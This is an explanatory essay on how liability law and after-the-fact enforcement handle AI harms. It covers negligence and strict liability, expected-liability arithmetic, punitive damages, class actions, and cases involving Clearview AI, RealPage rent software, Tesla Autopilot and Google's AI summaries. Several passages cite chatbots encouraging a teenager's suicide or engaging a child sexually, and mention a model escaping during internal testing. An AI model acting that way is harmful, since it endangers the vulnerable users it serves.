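# Which AI harms can be dealt with after the fact: detection, attribution and compensation

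## What after-the-fact enforcement is and what it needs

After-the-fact (ex post) enforcement is the set of legal consequences that follow a harm or violation: damages, fines, injunctions (court orders to stop or change a practice) and prosecution. Advance (ex ante) regulation imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing, reporting, licensing or approval. Most risky industries face both, but AI developers in the United States mainly face the threat of lawsuits. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the advance regulation of their work "anemic", although California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents.

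Enforcement after the fact can compensate victims and discourage future harm. Economists generally consider discouragement the more important purpose. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that insurance could compensate people far more cheaply. By several estimates, the liability system uses up a dollar or more in legal fees, litigants' time and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. The case for liability therefore depends largely on whether the possibility of having to pay makes companies more careful beforehand.

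That prospect is much more real for some AI harms than for others. Suppose a teenager talks to a chatbot about suicide for months, the chatbot encourages the idea, and the teenager dies. The conversation survives in the logs, so the family can see which product produced the words, when, and which company runs it. Families have already sued over deaths of this kind, as in Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025. In a contrasting example from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a criminal uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She will notice if money goes missing, but she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system, and so never think to sue the developer, however careless the developer was.

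### Who can enforce the law

The family in the chatbot case would bring a private suit under tort law, which lets injured people seek a remedy in civil court from whoever wronged them. The injured person (the plaintiff) starts the case. The plaintiff must then prove every element of the wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains. Judges make most tort law, so it applies to a new technology even if no legislature has acted. In the United States, it varies by state.

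State attorneys general and regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission can also bring civil cases under consumer protection or civil rights law, without waiting for a victim to sue. Where a safety rule exists, a regulator can fine a company for breaking it even if no one has been hurt yet.

Criminal law is for the worst conduct. A prosecution does not depend on a victim's willingness to sue or on the defendant's wealth, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for injurers too poor to pay damages. But the police still have to find the offender. In the bank theft, the obvious offender is the thief, who may be in another country. Convicting the thief would also do little to change the developer's behaviour.

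### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It is the default rule and, according to Ramakrishnan, the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. For example, a company might release a model without checking how criminals could misuse it and without reasonable safeguards, and someone might then use the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. A court would compare the company's precautions with those a reasonable developer would have taken. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring the industry's own standards would count heavily against the company.

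Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that building and releasing an AI system able to carry out cyberattacks by itself could conceivably qualify. They also warn that judges rarely add activities to this category and usually decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for a dangerous object that is no longer in the manufacturer's possession.

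The choice between strict liability and negligence affects a developer's care less than its other decisions, such as how many models to release. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on testing a model, and the testing cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 3 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm falls from $3 million to $1 million. Under strict liability the developer will test, because testing plus the remaining expected damages comes to $2 million, less than the $3 million in expected damages without testing. Under negligence it will also test, because a developer that has taken due care owes nothing. Strict liability leaves the remaining $1 million of expected harm with the developer, while negligence leaves it with the victims, so a developer under negligence has reason to release more models than it would if it bore the full cost. Shavell shows that the same problem arises for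 any behaviour that courts cannot easily write into the standard of care, including research and development. However, strict liability gives victims no reason to take care themselves unless the law also lets defendants use a victim's carelessness as a defence.

Product liability holds those who sell or distribute a defective product liable for the harm it causes. It mixes strict rules with others that look much like negligence, though people often describe it as strict, and the mix varies by state. Ramakrishnan argues that if a companion chatbot engaged a child in sexualised conversation and caused severe distress, existing negligence law would give the child no claim, because it imposes a duty to avoid purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Product liability might do better, since one of its tests is whether a product is as safe as consumers can legitimately expect. But a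 court would first have to decide that the model is a product, and no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is one. Even then, the doctrine would not cover harms that arise without a commercial sale, such as those from a model that escapes during internal testing or from many releases of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run).

### Six conditions for enforcement

Whatever the rule, enforcement has the same requirements. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an AI system and a defendant within a court's reach, bring a claim, and prove it. The law has to recognise the loss, and the defendant has to be able to pay. If any one of these conditions isn't met, enforcement fails, however strong the rest of the case is.

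It is mostly up to victims to notice harm. This can be a strength, because victims often know about a harm long before any agency does, but it works only when they can see the harm. A job applicant turned down by a biased screening tool may see only a polite rejection.

In the bank theft, enforcement fails at tracing, because the victim knows about her loss but cannot connect it to a model. Even a victim who suspects AI was involved may face several possible defendants: the developer that trained the model, another firm that adapted it, the deployer that put it into a product, and the person who typed the instructions.

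Victims also need a claim worth more than the cost of suing. Shavell gives an example in which a precaution costing one hundredth of the harm would prevent it with certainty, but the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. Nobody sues, so the company has no reason to take the precaution, even though society would be better off if it did. This problem is common when losses are spread over many people. Public enforcers can act instead if they have the staff.

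In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant was careless and that the harm would not have happened otherwise, which lawyers call but-for causation. If a third party misused the model, the plaintiff usually also has to show that the misuse was foreseeable. Courts in different states have disagreed on the similar question of gun manufacturers and shootings. Ramakrishnan adds that finding an expert witness is difficult too. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the independent groups that test models for dangers. Some probably still hold shares in those companies, and the groups depend on the companies for access. The article proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by urging a user to commit suicide, a jury should be allowed to find the developer careless on that fact alone.

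Some losses give the victim no legal claim, even with perfect proof. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer has no claim against the developer under current negligence law, because the injury is purely economic. It is even harder for anyone to sue over damage to an election or to the general quality of public information. Finally, a victim who wins in court can collect only what the defendant is able to pay, which seriously limits compensation for the largest harms.

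### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The question of when to rely on lawsuits and when to write safety rules long predates modern AI. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four factors that determine the answer, and Shavell's other work on the subject makes clear whether each factor favors lawsuits or rules.

| Determinant | Favours liability when | Favours advance regulation when |
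|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | the company understands its own risks better than an agency does | the agency knows something about the risk that companies do not |
| Ability to pay | the company's assets cover the harm it might do | the possible harm exceeds those assets |
| Chance of escaping suit | victims can identify the injurer and will sue | the harm is dispersed or hard to trace |
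| Administrative cost | harms are rare, so courts have few cases to decide | lawsuits would be many and expensive |

Shavell (2012) shows that negligence is inherently cheaper to enforce than regulation, because a court examines a company's care only after a harm, while a safety inspector has to check companies whether or not anything has gone wrong. But each lawsuit is expensive, which reduces this advantage.

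The 1984 paper concluded that existing practice was broadly sensible. Society leaves the typical accident mainly to liability and regulates activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment, and the four determinants tend to support both choices. AI does not fit neatly into either category, because the same model can give one customer bad advice and help another plan an attack.

The theory also does not require choosing between liability and regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) describes companies that differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how this varies across companies and so has to set one standard for all. That standard makes the safest companies spend too much on care and lets the most dangerous spend too little. Liability avoids this problem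 because each company responds to its own risk, but a company has less reason to take care if it might escape suit or be unable to pay.

If a company is certain to be sued for the harm it causes and can pay the damages in full, liability alone gives the ideal result. If the incentive from liability is somewhat weaker, combining it with regulation is best, because the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need on its own, and the threat of damages pushes riskier companies to exceed it. If the incentive is very weak, liability adds nothing and only regulation can control the risk. Much of the argument over AI is about which of these situations applies to a given harm.

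### Four positions on AI

The venture capital firm a16z, which wants policy to favour start-ups, argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and mostly leave development alone. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, made the firm's case by comparing AI to hammers. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, and lawmakers see no need for a special regime on how to manufacture hammers. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* argues that fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade practices are illegal whatever tool the offender uses, so legislatures should give enforcement agencies the money and technical staff to pursue them. It also recommends that courts presume users are liable for the outputs they prompt, unless the fault clearly lies with the developer, for example because it designed the product for wrongdoing, and that lawmakers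 consider capping damages. Much of the firm's reasoning is about competition, since audits and impact assessments burden a start-up more than a rich incumbent. The firm accepts that liability rules would be "paper tigers" without real enforcement.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also relies on liability but wants much more of it to fall on developers. Weil argues that developers create risks that other people bear, and that the law should make developers bear the cost. Economists prefer a tax for climate change because carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil expects the reverse for AI, where the risk added by a developer's decision is hard to measure in advance but the resulting harms should be fairly traceable. Weil favours strict liability because negligence requires only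 well-established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A developer that pays for every harm has a reason to look for better methods. For catastrophes too large to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages after near misses and compulsory insurance. Weil concedes that liability handles some problems badly, including election interference and harms that cross borders.

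Weil was replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, who give tort law a "subsidiary" role and would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. They see merits in lawsuits, because courts can judge each case on its facts as the technology changes, and an industry would find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. But a case can take years or decades, and lawsuits tend to miss very large or widely spread harms. They also worry that liability does least to restrain the companies that most need restraint, because a company that wrongly believes its model is safe will not fear liability.

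Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since become more critical of relying on liability alone, calling it "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". The article defends negligence as the best foundation for tort law in this area, partly because strict liability could discourage developers from offering capabilities that benefit people who never pay for them. The perverse effect is that a developer that investigates its model's dangers or discloses a harm may be giving evidence to a future plaintiff, which gives it a reason not to investigate.

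This dispute is about the first of Shavell's determinants. All sides agree that developers know far more about their models than any agency does. Weil concludes that developers should choose their own precautions and pay when they choose badly, while Ramakrishnan concludes that society must not weaken their motive to investigate their models and disclose what they find. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or to hire independent auditors, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. Ramakrishnan wants the law to require the investigation in advance and to give independent parties the power to check it.

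## How low odds, delay and thinly spread losses weaken deterrence

A company deciding how much to spend on safety weighs the cost against what it can expect to pay if its product does harm. This expected liability is usually smaller than the harm itself, because the company pays only when every condition for enforcement holds. Multiplying the chances together gives a rough estimate:

Expected liability = chance of detection × chance of tracing × chance of a claim × chance of proof × the smaller of the harm and the defendant's means ÷ (1 + r)^t

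Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of tracing covers only harms that someone has already noticed. The formula includes the defendant's means because a company with $3 million can pay only $3 million, whatever the damage. The last term accounts for delay, with r as a yearly interest rate and t as the number of years before payment. Money due in ten years costs a company less than money due today, since the company can invest it in the meantime.

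Suppose an AI product does $10 million of harm, its maker can easily afford to pay, and the chances are even or better at every step.

| Step | Factor | Expected liability so far |
|---|---|---|
| The product does the harm | | $10 million |
| Someone notices it | 0.5 | $5 million |
| Someone traces it to the company | 0.5 | $2.5 million |
| The victims claim | 0.8 | $2 million |
| They prove their case | 0.5 | $1 million |
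| Payment comes ten years later, at 7 percent interest | 0.51 | $0.51 million |

The company expects to pay about five cents for each dollar of harm. A $1 million precaution certain to prevent the harm would have left society $9 million better off, but the company would have lost money by taking it.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a developer that can spend $1 million on testing to cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 3 percent to 1 percent. Under strict liability, if the developer is certain to pay for any harm, testing saves it $2 million in expected damages. If it has only a one in ten chance of paying, testing saves it $200,000, so it has no financial reason to test. Testing is worthwhile for the developer only if its chance of paying exceeds one half.

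Because the terms are multiplied together, improving the least likely step usually raises expected liability the most. Raising a chance from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles expected liability, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only an eighth. The formula somewhat understates the deterrent because legal fees and bad publicity also cost a company money, though bad publicity also depends on someone noticing the harm and naming the company.

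### Measured claim rates in medicine

Nobody has measured these chances well for AI. In medicine, researchers have measured one of them by comparing what happened to patients with what patients did about it.

For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, physicians reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records in New York, and investigators linked those records to malpractice claims across the state. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, estimated that negligence caused 27,179 injuries, compared with 3,570 claims. That is 7.6 injuries for every claim, but the ratio overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because most claims in the sample did not involve an injury that the reviewers blamed on negligence. Localio and colleagues followed individual patients from injury to claim and found that only 1.53 percent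 of negligent injuries, or about one in 65, led to a claim.

New York might have been unusual, so Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the study with almost 15,000 records from 1992. They found the same poor match between negligence and claims, and 97 percent of patients injured by negligence did not sue.

These figures are decades old, and 1.53 percent is not an estimate for AI harms. Still, the patients had advantages that many people harmed by AI lack. They knew they were ill and which hospital had treated them, and the hospital kept records. The 0.8 chance of a claim in the invented example therefore looks too high.

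Claims against companies that weren't negligent also weaken deterrence, because taking care then saves a company only the difference between what it would pay if careless and what it would pay anyway. If a company expects to pay $0.51 million if careless and $0.2 million if careful, its incentive to take care is only $0.31 million.

### Raising damages to offset the odds

Courts can offset low odds by making the companies that do get caught pay more. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should equal the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay. In the invented example that chance is 0.1, so a court should award $100 million for the $10 million harm. The company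 then expects to pay $10 million, just as if it were certain to be caught. To offset the ten years' delay as well, the court would have to add interest, for a total of about $197 million.

Courts would find this hard to apply. A judge sees only the case before the court and has to guess how many similar harms never got there. The US Constitution also limits the size of awards. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The $100 million award, with $10 million in compensation and $90 million in punitive damages, is about as large as a US court could normally allow for that harm. A chance of one in 65, as in the New York hospitals, would call for a total award of 65 times the compensation, even if every claim succeeded.

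The multiplier also fails completely where victims can never trace the harm. The company will never be ordered to pay damages, so multiplying them gives it no reason to act differently.

The multiplier is also limited by what the defendant can pay. If the company in the example is worth $30 million, an award of $100 million costs it the same as an award of $30 million, and its expected liability is $3 million before allowing for delay. The multiplier works fully only if the chance of paying is at least the harm divided by the company's means, which here is one third. If the harm equals everything the company owns, the chance must be 100 percent, and no multiplier is needed. The multiplier therefore works best for moderate harms by rich companies that sometimes escape liability.

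Some proposals for AI would instead lower damages. a16z wants lawmakers to consider caps on damages and wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. It worries that a start-up could otherwise face a ruinous judgment for a harm it only partly caused. But if a developer and a bankrupt deployer were equally at fault, the victim would recover only half the loss, and the developer's expected liability would be half as large as under a rule that let the victim collect the full amount from either of them.

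### Delay and time limits

Delay also weakens deterrence in ways that matter more than interest. A company may close before anyone sues. If it has a 5 percent chance of closing each year, it has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, and the expected payment in the invented example falls from $0.51 million to about $0.30 million. The people making the decision may plan over an even shorter period. A manager who expects to leave in four years can ignore a payment due in ten years, while the money saved by skipping a test appears in this year's budget.

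The law also gives victims a limited time to sue, called a limitation period, which is commonly two or three years for a personal injury in the United States. Many states start counting only when the victim discovers the injury or reasonably should have. A statute of repose instead runs from a fixed event, such as the sale of a product, so it can end a claim before the victim discovers the harm or even before the harm happens.

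a16z wants lawmakers to consider a statute of repose for AI that would start when a product goes on sale. One of its models is the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars most suits against the manufacturer of a small aircraft 18 years after the first delivery. a16z argues that a deadline would reduce insurance costs, particularly for smaller developers. The effect on victims would depend on the length of the period, which a16z does not specify. A ten-year limit would leave most claims over a chatbot's bad advice untouched, because the harm usually shows quickly and developers replace their models often. It would cut off claims over the slowest harms, where deterrence is weakest already. It would also treat old open-weight models oddly. Someone harmed by a model released nine years earlier would have one year to find out and sue.

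Asbestos is the standard example of a slow harm. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. Many of the executives who decided not to warn workers had retired or died before most of the lawsuits arrived. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims, and later victims had to collect from a trust that paid only part of what their claims were worth. Proving the cause would be harder for people whom a biased lending model has turned down for years, because they have no evidence as distinctive as a disease with one usual cause.

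Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count the long-term effects of biased lending and the erosion of trust in information among the slow AI harms. They also worry about very fast harms, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a deepfake that goes viral in the last days of an election, because a remedy may come too late to matter. That is a good reason to want prevention, but speed does not itself weaken deterrence. A company that expects a large bill soon after the harm has a strong incentive to avoid causing it.

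### Thinly spread losses and group claims

If a company wrongly takes $5 from each of two million people, it gains $10 million and no victim has a reason to hire a lawyer. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a system based on lawsuits may consistently undercompensate groups like this, as well as people who cannot afford to sue. Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, argues in a commentary for CEPA, a think tank, that some valid claims in Europe never reach a court because victims lack access to logs and model documentation and AI companies can afford to fight for years. He thinks this matters most in cases of discrimination, damage to reputation and automated decisions, where the sums are usually low and proof is hard. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but then withdrew it.

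The main American remedy for losses spread thinly across many people is the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. In a class action for damages, the questions that members share must outweigh those that differ between them. This requirement is easier to meet when one algorithm treated everyone alike than when a chatbot had a different conversation with each user.

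Companies can often prevent class actions by putting an arbitration clause in their terms of service. These clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator, and many require customers to bring their claims individually. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple disputing a charge of about $30 for sales tax on a phone, though hardly anyone will arbitrate over that amount. But arbitration clauses generally bind only people who agreed to them, so they protect an AI company from its customers more than from strangers its product has harmed.

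Federal courts also require standing, so each person who recovers money must have suffered a concrete injury. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau's name-matching software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to outside businesses could recover for the false label, because the label had not concretely harmed the others while it stayed in the bureau's files. Beisner, Parasharami and colleagues (2026), in *The Class Action Chronicle*, report that courts have since treated standing as a substantial limit on class actions, and that a Ninth Circuit panel has ruled that judges cannot wait until after trial to decide whether absent class members have standing. State courts can apply looser rules.

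Legislatures can make small claims worth bringing by setting statutory damages, a fixed sum for each violation that victims can collect without proving what they lost. Illinois did this in its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting data such as fingerprints or face geometry. A victim can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook settled a class action under the act for $650 million.

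Fixed sums work like a crude version of Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, because the legislature sets them without knowing how likely each violator is to escape liability. They can be far too high. The restaurant chain White Castle warned the Illinois Supreme Court that, if every scan was a separate violation, it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers who had scanned their fingerprints on the job. The court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. Those workers knew who had taken their fingerprints, so there was little need for a large multiplier. In 2024 the legislature responded by allowing only one recovery per person for repeated collection by the same method. The law firm Sidley reports in *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) that the limit also covers lawsuits that were already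 under way.

### The Clearview AI settlement

The Clearview AI case tested most of these tools at once. The company copied billions of photographs from public websites and used AI to map the faces in them, so that customers could upload a picture of a stranger and find others of the same person. People had no way to notice that they were in the database. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, and the first federal lawsuit followed within days. Tracing the harm to Clearview was then simple, since it had built the database itself.

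If a million Illinois residents were in Clearview's database, the minimum statutory damages would come to $1 billion, but the company was worth about $225 million as of January 2024. A retired judge who mediated the settlement talks said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. A win for the plaintiffs at trial would probably have bankrupted the company and left the victims in line behind other creditors.

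The lawyers therefore negotiated for a payment equal to the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview, or about $51.75 million at that valuation. The class would get the money if the company went public or someone bought it. A court-appointed settlement master could also sell the stake or demand 17 percent of the company's revenue over a set period. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a new way to recover from companies that are effectively judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe).

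Clearview did not know whose faces it had, so nobody could write to the victims. The settlement administrator instead bought online advertisements, which it estimated reached about 70 percent of American adults. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025) that the class included most people in the country. The administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, fewer than one for every thousand class members. After lawyers' fees of 39.1 percent, about $31.5 million would remain, or roughly $250 to $485 for the average claimant. If 200 million people had claimed, the average would have been 16 cents.

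A group of state attorneys general objected that class members might receive nothing from the settlement, as Biometric Update reported in *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Other objectors disliked tying the victims' compensation to the growth of the company they were suing. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, accepted that an equity stake could be fair, but the Seventh Circuit set the settlement aside in July 2026 because nobody had negotiated solely for the class members who got the least. The agreement gave Illinois residents ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Hamilton compared this with asbestos cases, where people who are already ill and people who have only been exposed to asbestos want different things from the same fund. The case went back to the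 trial court six and a half years after it began.

A separate lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union changed Clearview's conduct much sooner. The 2022 settlement stopped the company from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois act. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. A court order may be a more useful threat than damages against a company that cannot pay them.

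### The rent-setting software cases

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and public enforcers accused it of pooling competing landlords' private data so that the landlords could raise rents together. A tenant cannot tell what the rent would have been if landlords had set prices independently.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), estimated how much pricing software added to rents. It assumed that landlords using the software were coordinating, which earlier research supported, and compared their rents with those in a model where each landlord maximised its own profit. The estimated extra cost averaged $70 a month per apartment, or 4 percent of the rent, and totalled $3.8 billion in 2023. The council considered this a lower bound, because landlords who don't use the software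 can also charge more when their competitors do.

Unlike Clearview's victims, these tenants had leases, and many of the defendants were large companies that could pay. In *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide*, Rico (2025) reported a first group of settlements worth more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest American landlord. By October 2026, the court had approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, totaling $359.9 million, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the tenants' law firms.

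That is a large sum for a class action, but it is less than a tenth of the estimated loss for 2023 alone, and the class covers seven years. The comparison is a little unfair because the council's estimate covers every landlord using the software, while Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, from the firm's co-counsel, notes that the litigation continues against other defendants. The defendants might also have won at trial. Even so, the settlements fell far short of the loss itself, and federal antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their loss, which is the correct multiplier when a violator has a one in three chance of paying.

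Some tenants probably lost claims because of time limits. The class period begins on October 18, 2018, exactly four years before the first tenants sued, and four years is the limitation period for federal antitrust damages. Tenants get nothing for overpayments before that date.

Tenants' arbitration clauses do not bind public enforcers, but the enforcers recovered little money. Minnesota's share of a nine-state deal with Greystar was roughly $483,000, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison announces $7 million settlement with nation's largest landlord* (2025). Another landlord, LivCor, also settled with nine states for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Greystar's payments to the tenants and the states total $57 million, or about $60 for each of the nearly 950,000 units it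 manages, which is less than the average overcharge for one month.

The federal government got no money from RealPage, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the settlement instead bans the use of competitors' sensitive information to set rents. A judge has since approved the agreement, WSOC-TV reported. The ban could be worth more to tenants than the damages. If it removed a tenth of the overcharge that the council estimated, tenants would save about $380 million a year. But the ban does much less to deter the next company, which can expect to keep most of the money it makes before anyone stops it.

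### A scale for comparing harms

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts risks by how well compensation works for them, using Louis Pauly's measures of a risk's complexity and the time available to respond. Private insurance works well for simple, fast harms to identifiable victims and badly for slow, diffuse ones such as environmental damage. For lawsuits, it helps to split complexity into how widely a loss is spread and how well victims can trace it, because these problems have different remedies. For example, a class action can combine many small losses, but it doesn't help victims who can't identify the defendant.

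| Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Someone notices within a year | Someone notices within one to five years | Nobody notices for more than five years, if ever |
| Diffusion | Each victim has lost enough to sue alone | Victims need a class action or a public enforcer | Losses are so thin, or victims so hard to identify, that even a class action compensates few of them |
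| Attributability | Victims lack usable evidence, or the defendant is out of reach | Evidence exists, but the defendant holds it or can seriously dispute the link | Records tie the harm to a particular system and a defendant within reach |

Low scores for latency and diffusion and a high score for attributability favour enforcement. Compensability is rated "yes" if the law recognises the loss, money can make it good and the defendant can pay, "partly" if this is true for only some victims or some of the loss, and "no" otherwise. The cut-offs are judgments. Five years is roughly when a payment discounted at 7 percent a year has lost 30 percent of its value and many limitation periods have expired.

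Clearview scores medium for latency, since it started in 2017 and the exposé came in 2020, and high for both diffusion and attributability. Its harm was only partly compensable because the company had so little money. The rent cases score medium for latency, diffusion and attributability, and their harm was compensable. Asbestos scores high for latency, low for diffusion and medium for attributability, since many workers had handled several manufacturers' products. Its harm was partly compensable.

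## Finding the AI system and proving that it caused the harm

Crashes involving driver-assistance software are among the easiest AI harms to trace. The victims know about the crash at once, the manufacturer is known, and the software records its camera footage. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator began requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes in which such software was running shortly before the impact. Even so, one lawsuit over such a crash nearly went to trial without its most important evidence.

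### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, before the reporting requirement existed, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent to look for it, went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides Leon family, who also sued Tesla.

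Almost immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a record of it, called a collision snapshot, and then marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the plaintiffs spent years trying to get this record from Tesla, which said it did not have it. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, and a hacker working for them found the snapshot within minutes of opening a copy of the computer's contents. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The judge found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld it on purpose, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

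The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla used the same video to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

In August 2025 the Benavides jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). Benavides was the first of these cases in which the victims were bystanders, so Tesla could blame the driver,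 McGee, but not the people suing it.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

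The plaintiffs blamed the crash on three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) supports Tesla and argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, especially since McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator. What other cars could do is relevant to whether Tesla's design was reasonable, but causation depends on whether the same Model S would still have crashed with the missing features. If Autopilot had refused to run on that road, McGee might have left his phone on the floor, or he might have reached for it anyway. No snapshot can show which he would have done, so the jury had to decide which was more likely.

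### Google's liability for its AI summaries

When an AI system produces a false statement from other people's web pages, the victim may know where it appeared but not who is legally responsible. In January 2026 two Munich publishers found that Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, described them as known for dubious business practices. It had confused them with unrelated companies. The overview appeared when someone searched for the name of the business with the German word for a fraud scheme, which Google's autocomplete suggested.

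The publishers first had to prove that the text had appeared, because Google's overview had since changed. They happened to have emails with copies of the overviews attached and a printout of a whole results page. In LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court accepted this evidence and, on May 28, granted an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

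Google argued that it was only passing on information from other websites and so would be liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies, and only Google could influence the algorithms that had made the connection. The court added that, under Google's view, victims of a false statement that was not obviously unlawful could have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the statement.

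To get the injunction, the publishers also did not have to show that any customer had read the overview and gone elsewhere because of it, which is the hardest part of a damages claim.

Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reported that a Berlin court took the opposite view in early June, though in a different context, treating AI overviews as another form of search result. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees a trend towards the Munich court's view, citing rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question.

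### Evidence in other AI cases

Most AI systems that cause harm do not leave behind a wrecked machine with a computer that investigators can examine, so victims have to rely on other kinds of evidence, each of which has a large gap.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | What a user asked, what the model answered, and when | The company holds them and may delete them |
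| Provenance marks | Which company's system produced a picture or text | They do not identify the user, who may be able to remove them |
| Incident databases | Similar harm had happened before | They say little about how the harm in this case came about |
| Court-ordered disclosure | What the company tested and knew | The victim must usually have sued the right company already |

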